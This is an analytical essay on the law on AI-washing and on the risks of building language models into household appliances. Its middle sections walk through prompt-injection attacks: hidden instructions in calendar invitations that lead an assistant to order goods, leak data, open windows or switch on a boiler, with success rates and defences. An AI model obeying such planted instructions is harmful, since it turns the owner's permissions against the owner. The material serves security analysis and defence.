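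The SEC's complaint about Nate concerns a more extreme case. The shopping app's "AI" was partly contract workers typing in orders, and federal prosecutors also charged its founder with fraud. According to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*, the SEC's head of enforcement says staff are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly.

Securities law is the most direct check on the AI talk that Li found investors reward, but, like advertising law, it allows true statements about useless features. A chief executive who truthfully tells investors that every refrigerator now includes Gemini has not misled them, even if owners never use it. Saying that owners love it, despite having data that shows they don't, would mislead them.

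### Competitors and customers

A company that loses business to a competitor's false advertising can sue under the federal Lanham Act. It has to show that the competitor made a false or misleading statement of fact in commercial advertising, that the statement was likely to deceive a substantial part of the audience and affect purchases, and that it harmed the company or was likely to. If the statement is literally false, such as "AI-powered" on a product with no AI, the court can presume that it deceived people. If the statement is only misleading, the company usually needs a survey of buyers to show deception.

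The main attraction of suing a competitor is speed, because a court can halt an advertising campaign before trial and the company suing doesn't have to wait for the FTC to act. Troutman describes competitors as already using the law against AI-washing, but names no such suit. Companies may hesitate partly because those that exaggerate their own AI claims risk a countersuit, and in the two-firm game both companies end up with "AI" on the box.

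Customers can sue together in a class action. The largest example is *Landsheft v. Apple*, in which iPhone buyers alleged that Apple had advertised its Apple Intelligence AI features before they were ready. In May 2026 Apple agreed to a proposed $250 million settlement covering about 37 million phones bought between June 2024 and March 2025.

Troutman gives the expected payment as $25 to $95 per phone. If the owners of all 37 million phones filed claims, the payment would be less than $7 per phone before legal fees. Payments can reach $25 only if owners claim for no more than 10 million phones, or 27%, so the estimate assumes that most owners won't file claims.

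The buyers complained that they had paid for features they didn't get. Their claim didn't depend on whether those features would have been useful. A buyer who received every advertised feature on the first day but used none of them could not have brought the same claim.

### Industry bodies, states and other countries

The advertising industry also polices itself through the National Advertising Division (NAD), a nonprofit program whose decisions are not legally binding. Protzmann's *AI Washing and the Law* describes three NAD cases. The NAD questioned Apple's use of "Available Now" for features it had not released, and a Google video that made Gemini look faster and smoother than it might be in use. It also objected to Microsoft's productivity claims for Copilot because they were based on what users believed about their own productivity.

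The Microsoft decision is the most relevant to needless AI features. In the computer mouse experiment, students described a supposedly AI-assisted mouse as faster, although it was the same mouse. If companies could cite such impressions as evidence, they could easily present a useless feature as productive. By asking for objective data, NAD came close to requiring a comparison of work with and without the feature. But Microsoft needed the data only because it had advertised a gain in productivity.

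State attorneys general can act under their own consumer laws, many modeled on the FTC Act. Texas settled with Pieces Technologies in September 2024 over the accuracy of its AI summaries of hospital records. More recently, states have focused on AI that supposedly replaces a licensed professional. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) cites Pennsylvania's action against Character.AI, a chatbot company, as a leading example. State consumer laws could also apply to household goods, and they often give states more freedom than the FTC has to recover buyers' money.

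Other countries also rely mostly on general advertising law. A 2005 European Union directive bans commercial practices that mislead the average consumer and lets courts and regulators require a seller to prove its factual claims. Canadian law requires adequate testing before a company makes a claim about a product's performance. The Australian, British and Italian cases over Microsoft 365 rest on consumer laws that apply to any product.

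### The dispute over how far the FTC should go

Rytr is the only case in the table that the FTC has reversed. Its software could write an unlimited number of customer reviews from very little information, and added specific details the user had not supplied. Some subscribers produced tens of thousands of reviews. The FTC voted 3–2 to act, with its two Republican members, Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, opposed. The resulting order banned Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews.

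In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI. It directed agencies to review actions taken under the previous administration's AI policy (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). In July the administration's AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review its investigations and past orders, and to seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC set aside the Rytr order on December 22, 2025. According to Krawiec, the FTC had reopened and cancelled a final order on its own initiative only once or twice in the previous two decades.

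Ferguson argued that almost any tool has both legal and illegal uses. In its new order, the FTC wrote that banning one because somebody might use it for fraud "risks strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle." That is a good argument about a general writing assistant, but a weaker one about a feature designed to write reviews, because a review full of invented details is false for almost anyone who posts it. An honest customer could still use it as a draft and correct the details.

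The reversal barely changes the law on AI-washing, because the FTC had not accused Rytr of lying about its software, which did work. The FTC also still uses one legal theory from the Rytr complaint, that a company is liable for giving others the means to deceive. In the Cox Media case, it applied this theory to the two smaller firms that supplied Cox Media's marketing materials. A model provider that gave appliance makers false sales material could face the same charge.

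Lawyers disagree about whether enforcement has weakened. Fleischaker thinks scrutiny has intensified, while Fernandes and colleagues describe federal regulators as less active. DLA Piper's counts imply eight new FTC cases in 2024, four in 2025 and one so far in 2026. But the FTC has also finished older cases, including those against Growth Cave and Air AI. Ferguson told Congress in April 2026 that acting against deception helps the AI market grow.

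In 2026 the FTC proposed extending the law through a policy statement under which companies that "alter or steer" a model's answers to comply with state AI laws may be deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government should not make itself the arbiter of truth. The dispute is about whether a model's answers are accurate, and neither side proposes that the FTC should decide whether a product needed a model.

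### A true claim about a useless feature

A truthful advertisement for a useless feature breaks none of these rules. If a company advertises a refrigerator door that opens by voice, reasonable buyers will understand the claim correctly. The claim may well affect their decision to buy, but the company can have tests showing that it is true.

The FTC's 1983 statement makes this limit explicit. The agency does not need to decide whether buyers' preferences are justified. This principle mainly helps buyers. In the 1934 Supreme Court case that the statement cites, lumber companies that had sold one kind of pine under the name of another could not excuse themselves by arguing that it was just as good. But the principle also means that the FTC can't object when someone asks for a refrigerator with a language model and gets one.

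A company also does not have to disclose that few people will use the feature. Under the 1983 statement, leaving out information is not always deceptive, even when buyers would benefit from having it. Selling a product implies that it is fit for its purpose, but a refrigerator with a pointless chatbot meets that standard because it still keeps food cold.

Deception law comes closest to covering useless products when the seller promises a benefit that few buyers will get. In 1965 the FTC ruled against the maker of an iron tonic advertised as a cure for tiredness. The tonic helped only the small minority of people whose tiredness came from a lack of iron, and the FTC found that this mattered to buyers. By the same reasoning, a company that says its product reduces food waste might have to disclose that most households will see no difference.

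Section 5 also bans unfair practices, even when they involve no deception. The FTC used this power to make sellers of home insulation test it by a standard method and advertise the result, because buyers had no other way to compare products. To use the same power against a useless feature in a refrigerator, the FTC would have to show substantial harm that buyers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits. Buyers can avoid the harm if they can still buy a refrigerator without the feature.

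The other legal routes fail for the same reason as deception law. Investors were told the truth, competitors have no false statement to sue over, and customers got what the advertisement promised. A company that advertises "saves $200 of food a year" needs evidence of that saving, while one that advertises only "with AI" just has to show that the product includes AI. Companies therefore have more reason to keep an advertisement vague when the feature does less for buyers.

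## How an added language model opens a product to attack

Advertising law doesn't prevent sellers from adding a useless language model to a product if they describe it truthfully. The model can still leave the buyer worse off because it adds to the product's attack surface, the points where an outsider can try to make the product misbehave or leak data. Wi-Fi, apps and cameras also add to the attack surface, but a language model brings a weakness that ordinary software lacks, because text written by a stranger can act as a command.

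### Instructions and data in the same stream

A calendar program stores and displays the title of an appointment. If the title is "buy milk", the program shows those words without acting on them.

When a language model answers a question about the day's appointments, it receives the product maker's instructions, the owner's question and the appointment titles as one run of text, then predicts what should come next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. The paper's example is a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate can hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may obey. In this attack, called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material a language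 model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them.

Databases have a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces both problems to a failure to separate instructions from input. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs data as a command. David C thinks language models may never get an equivalent fix, because they receive instructions and data through the same channel. He warns in the post that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs."

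### From an invitation to an effect

Suppose a refrigerator's language model can read the household's calendar and order groceries. A stranger sends an invitation containing a hidden instruction to order groceries, and the calendar adds the event. When the owner asks what is scheduled for the day, the software passes the day's entries to the model along with the question. If the model treats the hidden instruction as a request, it produces a grocery order as well as an answer, and the software places the order because the model acts with the owner's permission.

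Without the model, the same invitation would have been just a strange line of text on a screen. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a component that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks.

The harm from prompt injection depends on what the model can do. In Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint calls a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarize pages and a high-impact target if it can send emails or process payments.

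Software could check whether a command makes sense before carrying it out, but designers may omit that check. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) analyzes the design of a robot that uses a rented language model to plan its actions. It finds no independent check on meaning between the user's words and the robot's physical action. The analysis is based on a system diagram rather than a product on sale, so appliance makers may do better.

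### Three conditions for stealing data

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, lists three conditions that must all hold for an attacker to steal data through a language model: the model has access to private data, it is exposed to content that an attacker can write, and it has a way to send data out.

A refrigerator with a food camera, a calendar and a shopping account could easily meet these conditions. The private data would include the family's appointments and a record of what they eat. Strangers could write calendar invitations, product descriptions in the online shop, or the text on packages that the camera sees. An order sends information to a seller, so an attacker could use the shopping account to send private data out. The table describes a refrigerator whose model has no other connection, such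 as a web browser or email.

| Connection removed | Risk that goes | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping account | Unwanted orders, and data theft, because the model has no way to send data out | False answers, such as an invented appointment |
| Calendar | Theft of appointments, and commands hidden in invitations | Unwanted orders and theft of the food record, through text in the shop or on packages |
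| Camera | Theft of the food record, and commands printed on packages | Unwanted orders and theft of appointments, through invitations or text in the shop |

Removing the shopping account helps most, because it closes the only route by which data can leave. Willison lists 17 products in which researchers had found this kind of flaw by mid-2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The makers fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually in the same way, by blocking the route data took out. Attackers could still fool the models, but they no longer received any data.

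Willison's three conditions cover only data theft. A product can place an unwanted order without access to private data if it reads a stranger's text and has a working shopping account. A maker that checked only for those conditions could miss this risk.

### The Gemini calendar study

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated an attack that began with an invitation and reached a household device. They tested Google's Gemini assistant on the web and on phones, along with Google Assistant, which also used Gemini. They attacked only their own accounts, using calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. An attacker needed the victim's email address, and the attacks on the home also required the victim to ask Gemini about upcoming events.

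The study covers 14 kinds of attack. In the attacks on the home, a calendar invitation led Gemini to switch on a boiler, turn on lights or open windows. The boiler and windows didn't need their own language model to be vulnerable, because Gemini could control them through Google Home. Other attacks deleted appointments, leaked email subjects or started a video call that showed the user to the attacker.

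To rate these threats, the researchers adapted a standard from car security. They scored each threat for operational, financial, safety and privacy impact, then combined the worst of the four scores with a likelihood score based on how easy the attack was.

| Impact | Boiler or lights | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Minor | Minor |
| Financial | Minor | Negligible |
| Safety | Moderate | Severe |
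| Privacy | Negligible | Critical |
| Overall risk | High | Critical |

The operational impact was minor because an owner can easily switch off a boiler or close a window. The safety impact of an open window was severe because a burglar could climb in. The "critical" rating came from the privacy impact, because someone could photograph the resident through the window.

The researchers rated 73% of the threats as high to critical, but their list puts ten of the 14, or 71%, in that range. The scale is also rather severe, because its "moderate" safety level includes negligible effects on the home, so an attack that turns on a light counts as a high risk. The likelihood score measures how easily someone could carry out an attack, not how many people try.

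The researchers informed Google in February 2025. Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks, but it treated the problem as a high priority. Before the researchers published, Google added more requests for user confirmation of sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and software that detects injected instructions.

Nassi and colleagues estimated that the defenses they recommended would lower every risk to medium or below. They assumed that an attacker would then need expert knowledge, a cluster of specialized computers and months of preparation. They did not test this assumption by attacking a defended system.

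### How often attacks succeed

Some of these attacks still work on newer models. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) mentions an August attack that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a password.

Large tests give a better idea of how often such attacks work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was compromised at least once, with success rates from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In another test, *INFUSE* (2026), attackers compromised an average of 19.6% of runs when a language model judged the results, or 15.4% when fixed rules were used. That average includes old, small models such as GPT-4o-mini.

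The best models have since improved a lot. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published results on a test from the security firm Gray Swan. The results show how often an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
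| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic has a stake in this comparison, but the differences are large. The GPT-5.6 figures matter most for appliances, because a refrigerator maker that pays for every request over ten years has good reason to rent a cheaper, less capable model. Of the three GPT-5.6 versions, Sol is the most capable, and the other two are easier to attack.

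Even a very low success rate can be a problem for a product with many owners. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against Sol. If an attacker sent one message to each of a million households and every message reached the model, 2,000 attacks would succeed against Opus 5 and 31,000 against Sol. Real attackers would probably succeed less often, because they know less about their targets and companies can block a message once they notice it.

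Results also vary with the model's task. According to VentureBeat, the older Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. When it operated a computer through the screen, an attacker with 200 attempts got through 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. A maker therefore can't rely on a model's score from another setting, and nobody seems to have published a score for a model built into a refrigerator.

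### What defenses can do

Companies can train a model to ignore injected instructions, filter what it reads, restrict what it can do, or ask the user to confirm its actions. Anthropic's browser test shows that these defenses can work well together. Without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% of the time against Opus 5, with both models using extended reasoning. Anthropic then added one filter for incoming text and another for the model's actions, and none of 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded (ten in each of 129 scenarios). This is an excellent result, though a true success rate of about 0.2% could also have produced it.

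A filter that blocks attacks can also make the model less useful. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard stopped every attack in a fixed set aimed at DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but the model's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. When the researchers' software generated new attacks adapted to the filter, 8.2% worked. Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

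Many filters look for commands, but an attacker can plant a false fact instead. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Amazon with 90 office, software and shopping cases. In one, a model must settle a buyer's complaint using the shop's order record, which allows a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence falsely gives the authorized amount as $1,074.99. A defense that detects and removes injections cut the success rate of planted commands to 2.4%, but false statements about the current situation still worked 12.1% of the time. Restricting the model's tools barely helped, lowering overall success from 17.0% to 15.4%, because the model needed the same tools to do its job. The five models tested are no longer the newest, so current rates may be lower. A refrigerator with a language model could face the same problem if it read a false message that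 the household had run out of milk.

In a home, the model also has to work out who is speaking. For *PromptShield Home* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues acted out 17 scenes, including some where speech from a television or text on a screen could pass for a command. Only three scenes called for the system to act. The researchers judged that simple detectors, such as one that listens for a wake word, would have acted in all 17. Most of the language model setups carried out none of the three actions, and every setup missed a person's fall. Seventeen scenes are too few for reliable percentages, but they show why a safety score alone can mislead, since a system that never acted would have been right in 14 of the 17 scenes.

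Fixed limits on the model's powers are more dependable than relying on it to judge every message correctly. David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and another programmer: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A refrigerator could follow this rule by blocking orders whenever its model processes an invitation from outside the household. The owner could still ask about appointments and order groceries, but in separate steps.

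Model providers don't expect to eliminate prompt injection. Gavish (2026), writing for Google in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says it is not something "you 'solve' and move on" from. The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, though it also presents Opus 5's browser result as a big advance. As of late 2026, a careful company can make its product difficult to attack, but the same attack may be easy on a product with a cheap model and no limits on what it can do.

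### Is the added risk real?

Connected devices were insecure long before they had language models. In 2016 malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices, largely by trying factory-set passwords. A refrigerator with Wi-Fi, a camera and an account would still have ordinary security flaws without its language model. Under the with-and-without test, only the risk that the model adds counts against it.

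Older weaknesses are worse in some ways. Mirai spread from device to device without any action by the owners, while an injected instruction does nothing until a model reads it, and even then it usually fails. But a maker can normally fix an older weakness with an update, whereas no update can guarantee that a model will never follow a stranger's instruction. A language model can also connect things that were previously separate, as Gemini did with a calendar and a boiler.

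Most of the evidence comes from researchers rather than victims. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents involving language model products already in use, and concluded that many attacks now unfold in several stages, like conventional malware. But the 36 include both demonstrations and crimes, so the total can't be used to measure how often people suffer harm.

Google searched an archive of billions of public web pages for injected instructions and found mostly pranks and experiments by individual website owners, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Some pages contained commands to delete a user's files, but Google thought these were unlikely to work. SecurityWeek adds that other pages tried to keep AI systems away, improve their own search ranking or offer helpful guidance. Malicious cases rose 32% between November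 2025 and February 2026, but that percentage doesn't show how many there were.

Google says it had to exclude many apparent injections that were examples in research papers and security articles. It left social media for a separate study. A search of public web pages also can't find instructions in private emails or calendar invitations, which are the more likely route into a household's assistant.

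Criminals have started to use prompt injection. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as people. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) describes criminals developing tools for such attacks. Both reports give clearer evidence of intent than of damage. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of a criminal using prompt injection to operate a household appliance.

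It would be a mistake to wait for a criminal attack before fixing a flaw. In 2015 two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet, and its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles although no criminal was known to have used the flaw. A hacked refrigerator is much less dangerous than a hacked moving car, but a demonstration can justify repairing either. Current evidence suggests that the risk added by a language model is real, probably small for most households today, and larger for products whose models can spend money or unlock things.

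### A risk with nothing to offset it

People reasonably accept security risks in return for something useful. An office worker who saves an hour a week with a model that reads email may decide that a small chance of a leak is worth it. The with-and-without test can include this risk as an expected loss, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by the harm it would do.

Suppose, with invented figures, that prompt injection harms one in 10,000 owners of refrigerators with a language model each year and costs each victim $2,000. The expected loss per owner is 20 cents a year, or $2 over ten years. A household that gains $300 from the model over that time should accept the risk, but one that gains nothing has only the expected loss.

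The average loss per household is tiny, but if the maker sells a million of these refrigerators, 100 households a year lose a total of $200,000. The benefits to other owners may easily outweigh that when the model is useful. If it isn't, nothing offsets the owners' losses, and the maker has no reason to count them unless someone makes it pay.

Even someone who thinks the chance of an attack is one in a million can agree that a useless feature isn't worth the risk. But the size of the risk matters in deciding how much to spend on prevention. An expected loss of $2 per refrigerator wouldn't justify a $50 safety measure.

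A useless model can also be nearly harmless. A chatbot that only explains how to store onions can't order anything or reveal anyone's appointments, and if nobody uses it, it may never read a stranger's text. Most of the risk comes from connections to accounts and devices, and so does much of the usefulness. A company that connects a pointless chatbot to more of them to make it useful also makes it more dangerous.

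Not using the model doesn't always protect the owner, though. Gavish notes that an injection may work without any direct input from the user. A refrigerator's camera, for example, can send pictures to a model without anyone asking a question. The worst arrangement is a model with many permissions running in the background for people who never wanted it.

Owners with disabilities may still find it worth the risk to give the model access to their calendar, camera and shopping account, and could opt in. For everyone else, an off switch should also cut that access, because only hiding the model's icon would leave the product just as open to attack.

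## What happens when a language model controls a device

A language model can also make a device do the wrong thing when nobody is attacking it. If a model that controls the heating misinterprets a request, it can overheat the house, whereas a chatbot that makes the same mistake gives the user a bad answer. Engineers use the term "actuation" for a device's physical actions, such as switching on a heater or opening a lock.

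### Two ways to make a room warmer

Suppose the room is at 21°C and someone says "make it warmer". A fixed program looks up the words in a list of stored phrases, finds the command "raise the thermostat by one degree", and sets the thermostat to 22°C. It responds the same way every time. If the person says "I'm freezing in here" and no programmer added that phrase, nothing happens. The program can also get a known phrase wrong. If someone who has just been adjusting a lamp says "make it warmer" because they want a warmer shade of white, the program turns up the heating. But it makes the same mistake every time, so the owner can learn to avoid it.

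A language model receives the sentence along with a list of the home's devices, their settings and the commands they accept, and then writes a command. It can interpret "I'm freezing in here", and it may work out from the conversation that "warmer" refers to the lamp, but it also has to select how much warmer to make the light.

Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026), in *Trail*, had three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 control a simulated home with two lights, a thermostat and a front door lock. Asked to make it "a bit warmer" at 21°C, the smallest model chose 24°C and the other two chose 22°C, which the researchers counted as correct. The researchers' own system chose 26°C. Told to "turn off the light", all three models switched off the living room light without asking which one the person meant. When told "good night, secure the front door", two models wrote commands in a form the lock would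 not accept, which could have left the door unlocked all night, and the third unlocked the door before locking it.

### Why the same words can give different results

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "22" has a 70% chance and "24" has a 30% chance (invented figures), the same request will produce a setting of 24 about three times in ten. A maker can have the software always pick the most likely piece instead, but the result can still change when the conversation, the list of devices or the model changes.

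In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues at Amazon (2026) ran each request three times through a larger Qwen model with random sampling on. In Amazon's own collection of smart-home dialogues, 6.3% of simple requests succeeded on some runs and failed on others, compared with 12.8% of requests that involved several actions or needed clarification. Weighted by how common each type was, the overall share was about one request in 12.

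They also tested pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it cheaper to run. The large model's average accuracy on a public set of home commands barely changed across most pruning levels, but 14.1% of individual requests switched between success and failure at some point. A maker could therefore install a pruned model, see the same average score, and still break a command that one household uses every morning. A small model refused 7.7% of valid commands before pruning. With half of it removed, it refused between 56% and 81%, depending on the pruning method.

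### What the benchmarks show

Most published figures come from simulated homes. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used 100 of them, each with at least 47 devices, and included requests for devices or functions that did not exist. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a fully correct response 0% of the time when a request involved several devices and every part was impossible. Adding four worked examples to its instructions raised this to 61.9%. The 0% exaggerates the failure, because there were only 97 such requests and GPT-4o often rejected some of the impossible parts. The scoring was also strict. About a third of GPT-4o's failures across the whole test involved formatting, such as unwanted quotation marks, which a real product could easily tolerate.

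Two newer benchmarks check what happens to the home after the model acts. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates rooms that warm up and dry out over time. *SMH-Bench* (researchers at the appliance maker Midea and several universities, 2026) includes a home with 135 devices and counts it as a failure if the model changes a device it should have left alone. The table shows one strong model from each benchmark.

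| Type of request | HomeBench: GPT-4o with examples | SimuHome: GPT-5.1 | SMH-Bench: Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 74% | 86% | 94% |
| Plain command that is impossible | 87% | 92% | not reported separately |
| Vague or implied request | not tested | 80% | 92% |
| Scheduled or automatic action | not tested | 56–72% | 64% |

The tasks differ, so the rise from left to right is only rough evidence of progress. Newer models have since come out and probably do better.

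Vague requests that are also impossible cause more trouble. GPT-5.1 handled only 50% of them correctly in SimuHome. In one case, the older GPT-4.1 had to use a heat pump to warm a kitchen. The kitchen didn't have one, so the model switched on the heat pump in the living room.

Schedules are hard partly because the model gets no feedback on its mistakes. When a model sends an invalid command for immediate action, it gets an error message and can try again. In SimuHome, more than 40% of successes on plain commands, across four models, came after such a correction. When a model schedules a command, it gets only confirmation that the system has stored it, and no error message if the command later fails.

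Better reasoning also takes time. GPT-5.1 took 79 seconds on average to carry out a plain command in SimuHome. GPT-4.1 was nearly as accurate, at 84%, and took 23 seconds, which is still a long time to wait for a light to turn on.

### Gemini for Home and Alexa+

Google and Amazon have rebuilt their voice assistants on language models, as Gemini for Home and Alexa+. Google started replacing Google Assistant with Gemini in homes in October 2025. A post on the Google Nest Community site said Gemini would support all the same actions but might respond differently. Some users found it less helpful than the old assistant, according to Android Central's *This Google Home update improves Gemini's voice assistant and simplifies AI descriptions*.

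In its March 2026 release notes, Google (2026) announced fixes for two ambiguous commands. "Turn off the kitchen" would now affect only lights, and not, for example, a smart plug that powers a freezer. "Turn off all lights" would apply only to the home the user was in, not to a second home on the same account. Each fix gives the phrase one set meaning, which a fixed program would have given it from the start.

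Later updates dealt with other basic faults. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs* that in October Google worked on a bug that made Gemini complain about misunderstanding commands nobody had given. In November it sped up common commands and fixed a bug that made Gemini forget which lights it had just switched off. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes*, describes some users as warming to the assistant, mainly because it responds faster. But Walker (2026) notes in *Poll* that several readers who commented on the end of Google Assistant did not see Gemini as an upgrade. People with complaints are more likely to comment, and release notes list faults but not how often they occurred, so these sources don't provide an error rate.

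Neither company appears to have published one. Zhang and colleagues at Amazon tested Qwen models, not Alexa+ itself, on the company's own dialogues. They reported only how much accuracy changed after pruning, because the data is proprietary.

Gemini has been optional on Google's home devices so far, but it will replace Google Assistant on all of them on August 2, 2027, even for owners who prefer Assistant (Schenck, 2026, *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*).

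### From an error rate to a year at home

There is no published rate, so this example assumes that a household gives 20 commands a day, or 7,300 a year, and that one in 100 wrong actions is dangerous, such as unlocking a door at night or leaving a heater on.

| Assumed error rate | Wrong actions per home per year | Dangerous actions per home per year | Dangerous actions per year in a million homes |
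|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 37 | about 0.37 | 365,000 |
| 0.05% | about 4 | about 0.04 | 36,500 |

At the higher rate, a dangerous action would happen in a given home about once every three years. At the lower rate, it would happen once every 27 years. Most households would never notice a problem that rare, but a company with a million customers would still have 100 cases a day.

Even an error rate of 0.5% may be optimistic, since Gemini 3.1 Pro failed about 6% of plain commands in SMH-Bench. However, a benchmark failure can be a harmless refusal, and real households mostly repeat a few commands that makers can test thoroughly. The share of errors that are dangerous also depends on what the model controls. It is close to zero in a home with only smart lamps and much higher in one with a smart oven and a smart lock.

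### Let the model propose and a fixed program decide

Engineers can limit the harm by having the model propose an action and a fixed program decide whether to carry it out. Nagaraja and colleagues found no such independent check in the robot design they analyzed. They treat the model as an "untrusted advisor", meaning that any of its output might be unsafe.

Suppose the model responds to "make it warmer" by proposing 26°C. The program checks that the thermostat exists and accepts the command, then that 26°C is within the permitted range. Both checks pass, but a third rule requires confirmation for any change of more than two degrees, so the speaker asks the owner before changing the temperature. This will occasionally annoy someone who does want 26°C.

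Heat, locks and motors need the strictest limits. A heater should have a maximum temperature and running time, plus a thermal cut-out that breaks the circuit if the heater overheats, whatever the software does. The model could be allowed to lock a door but not to unlock it without a code or a fingerprint. A motorized door should stop when it meets resistance, as garage doors already do.

Masood and colleagues built some of these limits into Trail, which chooses a room, a device and an operation from lists of what the home contains. It multiplies the probabilities of the three choices and refuses to act if the result is below 0.27. For example, it refuses if each choice has a probability of 0.6, because the result is 0.22. Ordinary code handles the arithmetic in requests such as "two degrees cooler". In a test that changed the homes or the wording, Trail got 85.3% of requests right, against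 69.8% for a similar model that wrote its own commands. When the home's records didn't show whether a device could do what the user wanted, Trail correctly refused 88.5% of the time, against 24.5% for the other model.

Trail also runs entirely inside the home, so it works during an internet outage, although the researchers tested it on a workstation graphics card that few appliances could accommodate. *Gemini for Home is finally learning that 'stop' means stop* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that local control of some lights and other devices through Google's home hubs is now faster and more reliable. But a hub can also fail, so every device that matters still needs a switch, dial or key that works without the internet, an account or a model.

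### What a fixed check misses

A fixed check can block an impossible or forbidden command, but it can't determine whether a permitted command is the one the person wanted. The living room light in the Trail example was a real device, and switching it off was a valid command. The 26°C setting was also within the thermostat's range, so only a rule about sudden changes would have blocked it.

Failing to act can also be dangerous. If a model refuses a valid request to turn on the heating on a freezing night, or writes a command that a door lock rejects, a program that only blocks bad actions has nothing to block. The system would have to check the result and alert the owner that the door is still unlocked. Immediate feedback also helps the model. In SimuHome, GPT-4.1 recovered from between 55% and 67% of its scheduling failures when the system reported immediately that a command had failed, but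 from at most 18.5% when the researchers only asked it to review its own schedule. A real home can't always detect a failure that quickly.

People also make mistakes when they write the rules. *From Ideal to Real* (Li, Ban and colleagues, 2026) lists ten rules for a simulated home. Some are sensible, such as never running the heater and the air conditioner together, and keeping the windows closed when everyone is away. But the written version of one rule requires the humidifier to be on when the air is too humid, while its formula requires the opposite. Another formula turns the heater off whenever nobody is home, which could freeze the pipes in winter. Still, a fixed rule is short enough for someone to read and correct.

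### When the model is worth its errors

The best argument for using a language model is that it understands requests a fixed program would reject. People say "it feels sticky" when they want a dehumidifier, or "the heat has me cooked" when they want the room cooler. In SMH-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 92% of vague requests correctly, sometimes by asking a question.

Models are less reliable when requests are loosely worded. In the Trail study, a model trained on home commands got 99.8% of requests right in HomeBench's original wording, which nearly always names the room, the device and the setting. It got 91.3% right when the wording was casual but still complete, and 77.1% when the request described just the desired result. The model is therefore least reliable on the requests where it is most useful, since a fixed program would handle the original wording well enough.

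A household gains from the model when:

*value of the extra requests understood > cost of the extra harmless errors + cost of the extra dangerous errors*

If a fixed program would reject one in 20 of the household's 7,300 yearly commands, and the model saves ten seconds on each rejected command, the time saved is worth about $15 a year at $15 an hour. At an error rate of 0.5%, harmless mistakes that waste 20 seconds each cost about $3, which leaves $12 to cover 0.37 dangerous actions. The model is then worth having only if a dangerous action costs less than about $33 on average. At an error rate of 0.05%, that limit rises to about $400. A fixed check that stopped nine in ten dangerous actions would raise the limit tenfold. These figures are assumptions, and someone who can't reach a switch might value each extra command the model handles at far more than ten seconds of time.

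A maker can improve the balance by having a fixed program handle the phrases it recognizes and sending only the rest to the model. The model would then handle 365 commands a year instead of 7,300, with far fewer chances to get a simple one wrong. The balance probably already favors using a model for lamps and music, but the maker should have to show that it does for an oven or a front door.

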